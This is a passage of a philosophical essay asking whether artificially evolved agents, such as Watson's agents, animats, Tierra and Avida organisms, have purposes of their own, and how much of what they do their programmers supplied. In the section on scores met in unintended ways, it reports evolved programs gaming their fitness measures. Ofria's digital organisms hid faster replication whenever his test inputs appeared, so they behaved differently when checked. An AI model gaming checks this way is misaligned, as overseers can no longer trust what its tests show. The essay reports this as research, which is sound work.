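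Swampman's heart would meet this standard almost at once, because his life would depend on it. The account still involves some history, since the heart muscle is alive now partly because the heart was pumping a few minutes ago, but that history goes back only minutes and includes no ancestors.

The theory needs to exclude simpler things that sustain themselves. A candle flame, for example, melts the wax that feeds it, but few people would say the flame has a purpose. Mossio and colleagues therefore restrict functions to systems that are "differentiated", with distinct parts that make distinct contributions.

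A further difficulty is that people pursue many things that do nothing for their survival, and some that endanger it. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea of self-maintenance from bodies to habits, which grow stronger with use. Each time a woman runs before breakfast, for example, she strengthens the connections in her brain and muscles that make her likely to do so again. A single habit is more like a parasite than a self. But many habits that depend on one another can form something with an identity to maintain, and an action can then go wrong by disrupting other habits, even if it does the body no harm.

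Barandiaran and Rama argue that a system with goal-directed behaviour must start an action in relation to a goal, adjust it when something gets in the way, and recognise success, persist or give up as appropriate. These conditions overlap with Watson's tests of equifinality and persistence. Their main example comes from Piaget's work on hidden objects. An infant who has repeatedly found a toy in one place will often look there again after watching somebody hide it in another. Barandiaran and Rama explain this as a failure of coordination among the infant's own goals and habits, so they can call it an error without asking what selection favoured in the infant's ancestors.

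Froese and Ziemke apply this way of thinking to artificial agents. They accept that an agent needs sensors and motors through which its actions affect what it senses next, but they deny that this is enough for anything to matter to the agent. They quote the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who argued that "something fundamental is still missing" in robots compared with organisms. Froese and Ziemke propose two requirements. The first is constitutive autonomy, meaning the system produces and maintains itself as a distinct thing. The second is adaptivity, meaning it regulates its own states and its dealings with the world to stay within the limits of what it can survive.

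Guckelsberger and colleagues show what goes wrong without these by questioning The Painting Fool, a program that paints portraits in a mood based on newspaper articles. If the program could answer truthfully, all its answers would lead back to what its programmer wanted. It read the newspaper because the programmer had told it to, and the programmer wanted its paintings to have an interesting story behind them so that it would appear more creative.

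Replacing the programmer's instructions with curiosity doesn't obviously help. Guckelsberger and colleagues describe a group of small robots that listen to one another's tunes and prefer those that are neither too familiar nor too strange. When the robots hear nothing interesting, they make up tunes of their own. Each robot's preference depends on its experience, but that doesn't explain why it should seek out new sounds instead of sitting quietly in a dark room. Curiosity might help keep an animal alive, but nothing comparable depends on the robot's taste in tunes.

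Watson's agents fail this test as well. They all had lives of the same length, so an agent that consumed only harms lasted as long as one that consumed only benefits. A store of energy that ran down would give the agents something to lose, but they still would not produce or repair their own networks. An agent could therefore have a complete selection history and still lack what Froese and Ziemke require.

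### The living cell

Fitch looks for the difference at a much smaller scale, in the living cell's ability to rearrange itself. He regards this ability, which neurons share, as a microscopic form of aboutness and a necessary building block for the larger kind. He says no existing computer or computer component has it. A transistor does not rebuild itself after damage, whatever program it helps run, so evolving the program would not give the computer this ability.

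The blog Conscious Entities (2008) raises two objections to Fitch's theory. First, much of the theory seems to depend on how neurons process information together, which sounds like something a computer could do. Second, even if a transistor is a poor substitute for a cell, a computer might simulate the cell's parts, perhaps down to its molecules. Fitch could reply, as Harnad might, that a simulated cell repairs nothing. The objection would then depend on whether self-repair is more like heating a room, which a simulation doesn't do, or doing a sum, which it does. Since Fitch defines the ability in terms of a cell's own material, self-repair seems closer to heating, but it is less clear why aboutness should require any particular material.

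### Two evolved brains with the same score

*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) compares two evolved systems that are equally successful but differ in their internal organisation. The animats, which are simulated agents, lived in a world 16 cells wide and 36 high, where blocks fell one at a time. They had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3, a task similar to the one in the experiment by Marstaller and colleagues. Each animat could have up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, with no connections between them at the start. After 60,000 generations, 13 of the 50 populations had produced animats that made no mistakes.

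One of these perfect brains was feedforward, meaning that signals passed only from the sensors through the hidden elements to the motors. In another, two hidden elements also affected each other, so it contained what Albantakis calls an integrated set of elements.

Her measure of integration starts with what one element's present state reveals about the rest of the system. For example, an AND gate switches on only if both of its inputs were on. If we find the gate on, we can rule out three of the four possible earlier states of those inputs. Albantakis calls this cause information and defines it as

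ci = D(p(z₍t−1₎ | m₍t₎), p(z₍t−1₎))

Here z₍t−1₎ is the state of the system one step ago and m₍t₎ is the element's state now. The first probability distribution takes the element's present state into account, the second treats every past state as equally likely, and D is the distance between them. A similar formula measures how much the element's state limits what the system can do next. The calculation gives equal weight to every possible state, not just those that occur while the animat is operating. Otherwise, two elements might seem connected only because the same block affects both.

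Integrated information, written Φ, is roughly how much of this mutual constraint is lost when we divide the system in the way that loses the least. If element X affects element Y but Y does not affect X, we can block influence from Y to X and lose nothing, so Φ is zero. If each affects the other, blocking influence in either direction loses something, so Φ is greater than zero. Φ is always zero for a feedforward brain, however well it performs.

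According to the theory behind the measure, a set of elements forms a single entity, with its own border, if its Φ is higher than that of any larger or smaller set that overlaps with it. In the integrated animat, only the two hidden elements of the brain are inside such a border, because the sensors receive signals only from the world and the motors send none to other elements. The feedforward animat has no such border, and Albantakis describes its brain as a cascade of switches.

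If we accept the measure, selection history is not enough to give a system purposes of its own. Both animats came from the same kind of selection in the same world and reached the same score, but one of them has no unified system that a purpose could belong to. Nobody could learn this from a complete list of mutations and scores without using it to work out the final wiring. Some of Watson's agents may have contained integrated sets, since their memory nodes fed signals back into the network, but we would have to calculate Φ from their weights to find out.

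One can accept the measure without crediting the integrated animat with a goal. Albantakis writes that it is "still a long way" from animats to agents with intrinsic goals and intentions. Two hidden elements can make very few distinctions, and she thinks having goals requires an enormous number of mechanisms. She also holds that information must exist physically to have any effect, whereas an animat's elements are simulated. A strict reader could therefore apply her result only to a physical device with the same wiring.

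If we reject the measure, the comparison shows only that evolution can produce two kinds of wiring that solve the same problem. On Millikan's account, both brains could have parts whose function is to help catch small blocks, because such parts helped the animats' ancestors reproduce. Albantakis concedes that a feedforward system with enough elements and time could in principle perform any task. A critic can reasonably ask why replacing a loop with a longer chain that does the same job should remove a system's purposes.

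The wiring matters in practice whichever side is right. Six of the 13 perfect animats had feedback connections. When the task was harder and needed more memory, animats of the same type evolved more integrated brains. Albantakis explains that a loop can do with few elements what a one-way chain needs many to do. Selection could therefore favour integration because it saves elements, and not because it makes the animat a single entity.

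### History as evidence

People who think a system's purposes depend on its present nature can still use its history as evidence. Mutation could remove memory nodes from Watson's agents as well as add them, so a node that survived in one family of agents for thousands of generations was probably doing something useful. An investigator would then have good reason to disable it to see what changes. A record of an animal healing after injuries and changing its diet when food ran short would be evidence that it maintains itself.

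Evidence about a system's history is most useful when the system is hard to examine directly. Albantakis could calculate Φ for an animat with eight elements, and knowing its ancestry would add nothing to the result. Nobody can do the same for the billions of neurons in a human brain, so facts about what human ancestors had to cope with may be a better guide. Those facts are not conclusive, though. The feedforward animat still had a Φ of zero after 60,000 generations of selection, and Swampman might have purposes that nothing in his past would lead anyone to expect.

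On an organisational account, a thermostat has no purpose of its own because its continued existence does not depend on the room's temperature in the way that a mouse's depends on food. This would be just as true if lightning had assembled the thermostat. A machine that had to feed and repair itself to go on existing could have purposes of its own, even if every part of it appeared in an engineer's drawings.

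## What the programmer still contributes to an evolved system

Nobody chose the strengths of the connections in Watson's evolved agents. But Watson wrote the program in which they evolved, and his argument assumes that their capacity did not come from him. To check that assumption, we need to separate what he put into the program from what the runs added.

### An inventory of Watson's experiment

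| Part of the experiment | Who or what supplied it | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| A grid of benefits and harms that an agent can tell apart only from two cells away | Watson | Why an agent needs memory to do well |
| The sensors, motors, hidden nodes and memory nodes that a network can have | Watson | Which mechanisms are possible |
| The score, which is benefits consumed minus harms consumed | Watson | What counts as success |
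| The rule that the best 20 of 100 agents become parents | Watson | Why high-scoring agents become common |
| The rate and kinds of mutation | Watson | How much offspring differ from their parents |
| The particular mutations | Random numbers | Which variants were available for selection |
| The nodes and connection strengths of the successful agents | The runs | How an agent turns what it senses into movement |
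| The way those agents move among the containers | The runs | How an agent earns its score |

Watson decided in advance that success would require memory, so any population that did well would contain agents with some form of memory. He did not decide whether a population would do well, or how a network would store the information it needed. Similarly, a teacher who sets a problem that only algebra can solve decides that the pupils who succeed will know algebra, but does not teach it to them.

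We can sort the contributions further by imagining changes to one at a time. If Watson had reversed the score, so that harms added points and benefits took them away, the agents would presumably have evolved to pursue harms, because "benefit" and "harm" are only the program's names for two kinds of entry. If he had kept the score but used different random numbers, the agents would probably still have pursued benefits, but with different weights and perhaps different nodes. Albantakis's 13 perfect animats are evidence for this, since only six had feedback connections.

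Nanay's test is whether the design is sufficient to explain a function. By this test, Watson's design is sufficient to explain the standard of success and nearly sufficient to explain the goal, at least in runs where the agents do well. It leaves the mechanism largely undetermined. Control runs could check each of these judgements.

A critic could object that the program determines the mechanism too. Computers usually generate random numbers by applying a formula to a starting number, called a seed, so the same program with the same seed would evolve agents with exactly the same weights. But Nanay's test is about what somebody designed a thing to do, and an experimenter doesn't normally pick a seed to get particular weights. The seed leads to those weights only through the lives of thousands of agents in the grid.

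Watson's role also differs from that of a thermostat's owner, who wants a warm room. Watson had no use for benefits. He made up the score to find out whether intentional behaviour would evolve, so the agents' goal was not a copy of one of his. He still decided what counted as success, much as the inventor of a board game decides what counts as winning without caring who wins.

### Whether a machine can originate anything

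People argued about what a programmer contributes long before anyone evolved a program. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) quotes her remark that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

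Watson knew how to order a computer to vary networks, score them and copy the best. He did not know which weights would make an agent remember what was in a container, so he could not have ordered those directly. Her remark that a computer does only what we know how to order fits Watson's agents if the order is the procedure for finding the weights, but not if it is the weights themselves.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered a version of Lovelace's objection that says a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly what they would do. He thought the objection wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He also doubted that people would pass a strict test of originality, since nobody can be sure that their own original work did not grow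 out of what they were taught.

Turing's first reply shows only that a machine can surprise us, and a surprising result might still follow entirely from what we put in. The point about teaching is more relevant to Watson. If any outside contribution ruled out originality, no mathematician who had had a teacher could originate a proof.

Later in the paper Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He compared the search for a good one with evolution, matching the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Watson's set-up is similar, except that he wrote his judgement as a score for the computer to apply.

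The dispute sharpened in 1960 over a program that played checkers (draughts). Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He described two kinds of game-playing machine. The simpler kind gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces gained and their mobility, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning machine also stops from time to time and uses the record of past games to work out which weighting would have fitted the games it won.

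Wiener wrote that a learning machine could play checkers markedly better than its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He granted that the list of factors was rigid, but the machine's tactics could be quite unforeseen, and he thought that even the weighting of its strategy showed originality. The programmers' decisions were still visible in the end game, where Wiener noted that these machines were clumsy because most of them used the same strategy from the first move to the last.

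Arthur Samuel, who wrote the best-known learning program for checkers while at IBM, disagreed. In his reply, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he said that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, only what has been put into it comes out. He held that the intentions it seems to show are those the programmer specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer".

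Wiener and Samuel agreed on how the checkers program worked. Samuel had chosen the factors and the rule for adjusting their weights, and the games determined the weights. They disagreed about whether writing the rule makes its results the programmer's. On Samuel's view it does, so any intentions Watson's agents had would be subsidiary intentions of Watson's.

Samuel's view is hard to test because it applies to every possible program. However long an agent evolved, and however little its programmer foresaw, it would still have come from rules that somebody wrote. Samuel thought the only alternatives to his view were believing in magic or believing that human will is an illusion and that people act as mechanically as machines. Someone like Dennett, who thinks that purposes can arise from mechanical processes in people, would reject that choice.

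Samuel did not change his mind. In draft comments on one of Wiener's papers from the early 1950s, Samuel (1981) quoted Wiener's earlier statement that the dangers of machines were not those of "an independent will and purpose". He thought this was still true, although computers had become far more complex.

### The Lovelace test

A test that looks for originality in what the maker cannot explain might seem to settle such disputes. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed one because they thought the Turing test rewarded programmers for tricking people. An artificial agent passes their Lovelace test if it meets three conditions:

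1. The agent produces some output, such as a story.
2. It does so by a process that it can repeat, and not through a fluke such as a hardware error.
3. Its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

According to *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), the third condition concerns explanations that appeal to the agent's architecture, store of knowledge and core functions. Surprise alone does not satisfy it. Marks (2022), in *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, stresses that programs often give unexpected results, and that what matters is whether the programmer can explain them afterwards.

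Whether a system meets the third condition depends heavily on how much time the designer has to explain it. Riedl reports the criticism that nothing can pass, because anyone with the resources to build an agent could eventually explain what it does, even if it is a learning system and they have to work out what data would have led to the output. But if the designer has only an afternoon, a program can pass because its code is long and badly written, and the failure to explain it would show only the designer's ignorance. Riedl's replacement test leaves the designer out. A human evaluator asks for something like a story with a talking cat in it, adds more requirements each time, and sees how many the agent can satisfy.

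Even an ideal version of the Lovelace test would not answer Watson's question, because explaining how a system produces its behaviour is different from explaining how it came to be built that way. Watson's smallest successful agents were so simple that a patient student could work out on paper why they made each move. They would fail the test, although nobody had chosen their weights. A large network might pass even if somebody had copied its weights by hand from another network.

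### The charge of smuggling

Critics of simulated evolution often say that the programmer builds the answer into the fitness function. This is true of a well-known program by Richard Dawkins, which starts from a random string of 28 letters and spaces, copies it with random errors, keeps the copy closest to the phrase "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", and repeats the process. The program reaches the phrase in a few dozen generations, but Dawkins had written the phrase into the fitness function. He warned that the program was misleading in this respect, because natural selection has no distant target.

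Watson's fitness function contained no weights and no description of a memory. It counted what an agent had consumed but did not specify how to build an agent that would do well. It did favor benefits over harms, so the objection that the programmer smuggled in the design is much stronger against the standard used to judge the agents than against the mechanism they evolved.

A fitness function can specify the desired result without specifying how to reach it. Taylor (2002), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems by Evolved Constraints*, evolved sets of genes to produce a chosen pattern in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state at each step according to the states of their neighbours. The program loaded the pattern from a file and scored each set of genes by how many cells matched it. But the grid had 408 cells, and each set had at most 50 genes, each of which set the state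 of one cell. The genes could directly control no more than about 12% of the grid, so the automaton's rule had to determine the states of the other cells. Under some rules, the exact pattern could never arise unless somebody supplied it at the start.

William Dembski and Robert Marks, the Marks who wrote about the Lovelace test, tried to measure what a search owes to its set-up. Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that some features of living things are best explained by an intelligent cause. Their measure compares two probabilities. Let p be the chance that a blind search finds the target, when every possibility is equally likely to be picked. Let q be the chance that the search under study finds it with the same number of guesses. The active information, in bits, is

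I₊ = log₂(q / p)

Suppose somebody has hidden a coin in one of 1,024 boxes and you may open one. With no help, your chance of finding it is p = 1/1024. If a friend truthfully tells you that the coin is in one of two boxes, your chance rises to q = 1/2. Then q/p = 512, which is 2⁹, so the active information is 9 bits. Your friend has helped you as much as the answers to nine yes-or-no questions that each halve the number of boxes.

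Dawkins's phrase is one of 27²⁸ possible strings, counting the space as a letter, so a single blind guess has about a 1 in 2¹³³ chance of matching it. If the program makes 4,000 guesses and almost always succeeds, its active information is about 121 bits. Most of this information comes from a fitness function that gives the number of correct letters in every guess.

The calculation is sound, but its implications are disputed. Critics reply that natural environments favour some outcomes too. A cold climate, for example, makes thick fur much more likely than it would be if every possible coat were equally likely. The biologist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English argued that a population of organisms that reproduce at different rates already does better than a blind search. They added that ordinary physics tends to give small genetic changes small effects, which lets selection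 improve a trait step by step. Dembski and Marks think that such helpful conditions themselves need an explanation. Their critics answer that this is a question about why the physical world is as it is, not a defect in the theory of evolution.

Active information is insufficient for Watson's purposes because it measures how much help a search received without identifying who or what gave it. A cold climate and a programmer's score could each contribute 9 bits. The figure also depends on what we take as the target and what we count as a blind search. If Watson's set-up made memory a thousand times more likely to evolve than blind chance would, the active information would be about 10 bits. We would still need the inventory to find out which parts of the set-up were responsible and whether he had chosen them for that effect.

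### Scores met in unintended ways

Researchers who evolve programs often get something they did not mean to ask for. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that moved their joints. He hoped they would evolve limbs or move like snakes, and he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid. They fell over, which gave them a high speed, and some somersaulted to keep going. To prevent this, Sims had to let the creatures settle before the scoring began.

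Sims did not plan the falling, but the creatures that fell succeeded by the score he had written. They failed only by the standard he had in mind, which was that they should move by their own efforts. A programmer can therefore contribute both a written score and an unwritten intention, and here only the score affected which creatures reproduced. Sims's surprise at the falling is poor evidence that the creatures had a standard of their own.

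A second case is closer to Watson's experiment. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved agents that met edible and poisonous objects and received a reward or a punishment for eating them. They changed which objects were edible in each generation, so that an agent would have to learn the difference during its life. The evolved networks did very well, though they had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The program turned out to be alternating food and poison, so a network could eat correctly by reversing its response after each reward or punishment, without registering what the object was. This strategy stopped working when the researchers randomized the order of the objects.

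The researchers' program contained this alternating order, although nobody had meant to supply it. To list what a programmer contributes, we therefore have to examine the program itself, because the programmer may not know everything in it. A behavioural test alone might not have revealed the order, since an observer who didn't know about it would have thought the networks were learning which objects were poisonous. Watson scattered his containers at random, which rules out this particular shortcut.

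We cannot estimate from these accounts how often such things happen, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose the best from 90 submissions. They also define surprise as a difference between the outcome and the experimenter's expectations, so it depends on the experimenter as well as on the system. They do think that surprises in digital evolution probably come most often from a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

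### Dog breeding and systems without a score

Lehman and colleagues compare a fitness function to a horse breeder's decisions about which horses to mate. Dog breeding is an even better comparison, because people have bred dogs for behaviour as well as for speed and looks. Shepherds bred collies that would stalk and circle sheep without biting them. The shepherds chose the parents, as Watson's program did. They did not design the collie's brain or invent stalking, which dogs inherited from wolves.

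Most people would say that a collie running round a flock wants to do it, even though its breeders had a use for the behaviour. If so, a purpose can be an animal's own even if people selected its ancestors for it. This partly supports Watson's case. But a collie also has needs that no breeder gave it, such as food, and it can be well fed or starve however well it herds. Watson's agents had no comparable needs, because only the score made a benefit better for them than a harm.

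Breeders don't always have the result in mind, either. Charles Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a definite aim, from unconscious selection, in which people keep and breed from their best animals. He thought the King Charles spaniel had changed a great deal since that king's time because owners bred from the dogs they preferred, without anyone intending the change.

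A more radical way to reduce the programmer's part is to remove the score. The biologist Thomas Ray did this around 1990 in a system called Tierra. He wrote a short program that copied itself, put it into a block of computer memory, and arranged for occasional errors in the copying. Each program received a share of processor time. When the memory filled up, the system removed mainly the oldest programs, though those that made errors tended to be removed sooner. Programs that copied themselves faster became common because they left more copies.

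Some of the programs that evolved were parasites. Ray's original program had 80 instructions, and one parasite had only 45. It lacked the instructions for copying and used those of a neighbouring program. Ray had not written a parasite or rewarded parasitism, but he had allowed programs to read their neighbours' instructions. As Taylor points out, programs in Tierra could interact with their surroundings only in a few ways that Ray had defined beforehand.

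The answers for Tierra are nearly the reverse of those for Watson's experiment. Ray wrote the first copying mechanism by hand, but he did not score the programs against any goal. A program's success depended mostly on how fast it could copy itself among the others, although the rule about errors was Ray's preference. It is also less clear that Tierra's programs behave purposively at all. A parasite that runs its neighbour's instructions does not obviously reach the same end by different routes, as an agent does when it steers round a harm.

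Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which digital organisms evolved in a direction the experimenter was trying to block. The organisms could replicate faster by performing certain tasks. The experimenter, Charles Ofria, wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, so he tried to stop their replication rates from rising. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system tested the mutant separately and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. The rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

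He then made the inputs in the test as varied as those outside it. Organisms evolved that performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could replicate faster afterwards.

Ofria was trying to prevent faster replication, so it was not a goal he had built in. But he had made the tasks advantageous, and his test made it beneficial for organisms to hide that advantage. He finally stopped the increase by tracking replication rates along each organism's line of descent and eliminating any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

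## Reading the full ancestry of a digital organism

Ofria could compare each organism with its ancestors because his software recorded parentage. A line of descent is the chain of ancestors from the first organism in a run to a given later one. If the software also saves every ancestor's program, a researcher can restart an ancestor, alter one of its instructions, or let it evolve again with different chance events.

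### Avida and a complex logic function

Ofria helped develop Avida, a software platform. As in Tierra, the organisms are small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors, and the fastest leave the most descendants. An organism's genome is a list of instructions, which its simulated processor carries out in order unless one sends it to another place in the list.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, started each population with 3,600 copies of a program they had written by hand. Fifteen of its 50 instructions copied the program, and the other 35 did nothing. An organism could speed itself up by reading in strings of 32 zeros and ones and outputting the correct result of a logic function. The hardest of the nine rewarded functions was EQU, which gives a 1 wherever two strings match and a 0 wherever they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give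 1001.

The only logic operation among the available instructions was NAND, which gives a 0 where both strings have a 1, and a 1 everywhere else. EQU takes at least five NANDs in the right arrangement. Lenski and colleagues gave larger rewards for harder functions. Performing a function that needed at least n NANDs multiplied the organism's speed by 2ⁿ, which is 2 for the simplest functions and 32 for EQU.

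EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In one of these, Lenski and colleagues took the most common program at the end of the run and traced its ancestors back to the beginning, counting a step wherever an offspring differed from its parent. They counted 344 steps, and EQU first appeared at step 111. Of those first 111 steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 reduced it.

One of the harmful mutations, at step 110, destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genome, but the next mutation in the line produced EQU. To test whether the harmful mutation had contributed to EQU or merely preceded it, Lenski and colleagues reversed that mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU. The organism lost the ability.

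The line of descent shows that the capacity was not there from the start. The hand-written ancestor could not perform any of the nine functions, and no single mutation could have given it even the simplest. But the rewards the researchers chose might still have made EQU likely, so they ran more populations with different rewards. When they stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler functions, EQU evolved in 124 of 360 populations, or 34% compared with 46% before, a difference that could be due to chance. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations, although more programs arose in these populations on average than in the original ones. EQU therefore depended on rewards for simpler functions, but not on any particular one of them.

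These results bear on the dispute between Neander and Sober over whether selection explains an individual's traits. Neander's argument requires a capacity that selection built up in steps, and EQU largely meets that requirement. But selection had not spread the mutation at step 110, which was harmful and carried by only two organisms. The record shows that both selection and luck played a part, and where in the lineage each mattered.

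### From sitting still to learning

Performing EQU is complex but not purposive, because the organism doesn't vary its means to reach an end. Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, used Avida to study something closer to purpose. Their first organism could only reproduce. Mutation could add instructions for sensing the current cell, turning 45 degrees, and stepping forward or back.

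Each organism began life at the start of a winding trail of nutrients. Its score was the number of new nutrient cells it visited minus its visits to empty cells, divided by the number of nutrients on the trail. A higher score made its offspring run faster. The organism could not sense the score.

The nutrients also served as signs. A nutrient on a straight stretch always gave a reading of 0, and an empty cell always gave −1. For each organism, the program drew new random numbers from 1 to 100 as the signs for left and right turns. A genome therefore couldn't encode which number meant "left", and an organism could find that out only during its life.

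Pontes and colleagues ran 50 populations in each of four environments, which differed in how predictably the trails began:

| Environment | Start of the trail | Populations that evolved to finish the trail | Of these, populations that learned the signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed turn | The first turn was always to the right | 18 | 3 |
| Two fixed turns | The first turn was to the left and the second to the right | 13 | 5 |
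| Nutrient cued | The number of straight-on signs before the first turn predicted its direction | 23 | 3 |
| Random start | Nothing predicted the first two turns | 0 | 0 |

All four environments had signs whose meaning an organism could have learned, but when the start was random, no organism got past the first turn. Pontes and colleagues concluded that learning could evolve only after simpler reflexes had, and that a predictable start made those reflexes useful.

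Most of the organisms that finished the trail used what Pontes and colleagues call error recovery instead of learning. Such an organism always turned the same way first at a turn sign, and if it landed on an empty cell, it stepped back and turned the other way. It made the same mistake at the next such sign. Error recovery typically earned 78–84% of the maximum score. The organisms that learned earned 97–99%, and some needed only one wrong turn.

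In a second experiment, Pontes and colleagues swapped the two turn signs most of the way along the trail. Some ability to relearn the signs evolved in only 18 of 900 populations. In 10 of these, the organisms could relearn any number of times, although their ancestors had never experienced more than one swap in a lifetime.

The researchers then traced 21 lines of descent that had led to learning. In every one, the organisms first evolved to move, then to sense, then to follow the trail by reflex, and finally to learn. In one line, a single mutation caused the organism to store the current sign in memory after recovering from an error. This turned error recovery into relearning and raised the score from 81% to 98%. The instructions for storing a sign had been in the line for many generations without affecting the score. Someone who compared only the parent and offspring would have seen learning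 appear all at once.

An organism that relearns does well on Watson's tests of purpose, because it keeps to the trail by changing its response when the signs change. Its ancestors' history of selection explains why it can learn, and its own history of wrong turns explains why it goes left at 37. An identical twin on a trail with the opposite signs would go right.

Pontes and colleagues also describe the evolution of an "intrinsic value system". Organisms evolved to retreat from empty cells, and when learning evolved later, this retreat served as the feedback that taught them the signs. The researchers did not find a separate part that judged events good or bad. The organism thus had an internal standard of error, which it used without access to the researchers' score. But this standard was closely connected to the score, which took away a point for each visit to an empty cell, so selection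 favoured organisms that treated empty cells as mistakes.

### Removing parts

In a knockout, a researcher disables one part of a system at a time, for example by fixing a memory node on or off to see whether an agent's score drops. Lenski and colleagues ran knockouts on the first organism to perform EQU in the population they had followed. It had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank left it unable to perform EQU.

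They could then look up each of the 35 in the line of descent. Eight had come unchanged from the hand-written ancestor. The other 27 had arisen by mutation, all but one before any organism in the line could perform EQU. Together, the two methods separate the parts of a mechanism that the programmers wrote from the parts that arose during the run.

Knocking out instructions one at a time can miss some that contribute to a function. In another population, only 17 instructions seemed necessary for EQU, although the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19. The evolved program had some redundancy, so when one instruction was removed, others performed its function. The knockout count is therefore a minimum for the number of instructions involved.

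A knockout can also implicate parts that have a more general job. Three of the 35 instructions were essential for copying the program as well as for EQU. Similarly, an organism that lost its instruction for stepping forward would fail every test of learning on the trail, but that would not show that the instruction stored what the organism had learned. The researcher has to check what else the organism can no longer do.

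### Replaying evolution from saved ancestors

A line of descent shows what happened in one run, but not how likely it was. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) describe a way to measure this in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*. The researcher restarts evolution many times from a saved ancestor, with different random numbers each time. The percentage of these runs in which the capacity evolves is the ancestor's "potentiation". If potentiation is low for one ancestor and high for a later one, something that happened between them made the capacity more likely to evolve. Biologists first used the method on frozen bacteria.

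In *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, Ferguson and Ofria (2023) applied it to a simplified version of the trail. Learning evolved in 16 of 200 runs. They chose four of the successful lines of descent and ran about 50 replays from every fiftieth step, then from every step in the stretch where the odds of learning evolving had risen most.

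In each line, at least one step raised the chance of learning by between 36 and 64 percentage points. The largest rise came from a mutation that was harmful when it occurred, 26 steps before learning appeared. The biggest step had no effect on fitness at the time in two of the other lines and was beneficial in the third, so tracking fitness alone could not have identified these steps.

With so few replays, small changes in the odds could be due to chance. The standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion of successes and n is the number of replays. For 50 replays with a success rate of one half, it is about 7 percentage points. A jump of 64 points is far too large to be sampling noise, but a dip of 10 points could easily be.

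The odds could also fall. In one line they rose above 50% at step 432 and had dropped to 20% by step 480. Ferguson and Ofria found that the earlier organisms contained instructions for storing the value of a turn sign. These instructions were not yet useful, and mutations broke them up.

Replays can also provide a version of Nanay's sufficiency test. If nearly every replay from the first organism produced the same capacity, the experimenter's set-up would almost be enough to explain it. In Ferguson and Ofria's experiment, about 8% of runs from the first organism produced learning, so the set-up made learning possible but did not guarantee it in any given population.

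Each run has an 8% chance of producing organisms that learn, so at least one success in 200 runs is almost certain. A researcher who makes 200 runs and keeps only the successful ones can therefore reliably get organisms that learn, even though she cannot predict how they will do it. Someone who inspected only a surviving organism and its ancestors would not see that the researcher had also selected among runs, so the record should include the runs she discarded.

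A line of descent can also leave out the cause of a change. Ferguson and Lalejini evolved 1,000 populations of programs to sort numbers into small, large and neither, and three populations succeeded completely. In one of the three, the chance of success jumped from 1% to 40% in a single generation, although the best score in the population did not change and no mutation occurred at that point in the dominant line of descent. The cause was presumably elsewhere in the population, for example in which programs happened to reproduce.

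When a step contains two mutations, ordinary replays can't separate their effects. Ferguson and Lalejini recommend building organisms that never existed, each with only one of the two mutations, and replaying evolution from those as well. Such experiments take a lot of computation. For the three successful populations, they ran 100 replays from every generation up to the first perfect solution, for a total of more than 36,000 extra runs.

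### Runs without selection

A feature can spread through a population without being useful. Suppose somebody had picked the 20 parents in each generation of Watson's program at random. With five offspring per parent, any two of the 100 agents would have a 4 in 99 chance of sharing a parent, so their most recent common ancestor would have lived about 25 generations earlier on average. The whole population's would have lived roughly 50 generations earlier. If that ancestor had a useless memory node, the whole population could have inherited it. Over 4,000 generations, this could happen many times.

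A bias in the program could have a similar effect. If mutation added memory nodes more often than it removed them, they would accumulate whether or not they helped the agents. Their presence alone in the final population is therefore not evidence that selection favoured them.

Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, considered how an observer could tell whether a system was evolving. Later work on their measures compares the system with a "neutral shadow", which *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes as a model as similar as possible to the original, but with all selection turned off. In Ecolab, a simulated ecology, the program applies the real species' changes in numbers to the shadow species, but shuffles them at random among the species. A real species builds up "activity" when it is more numerous than its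 shadow. In one such comparison, the real and shadow distributions crossed at an activity of 50, and anything above that was very likely due to adaptation.

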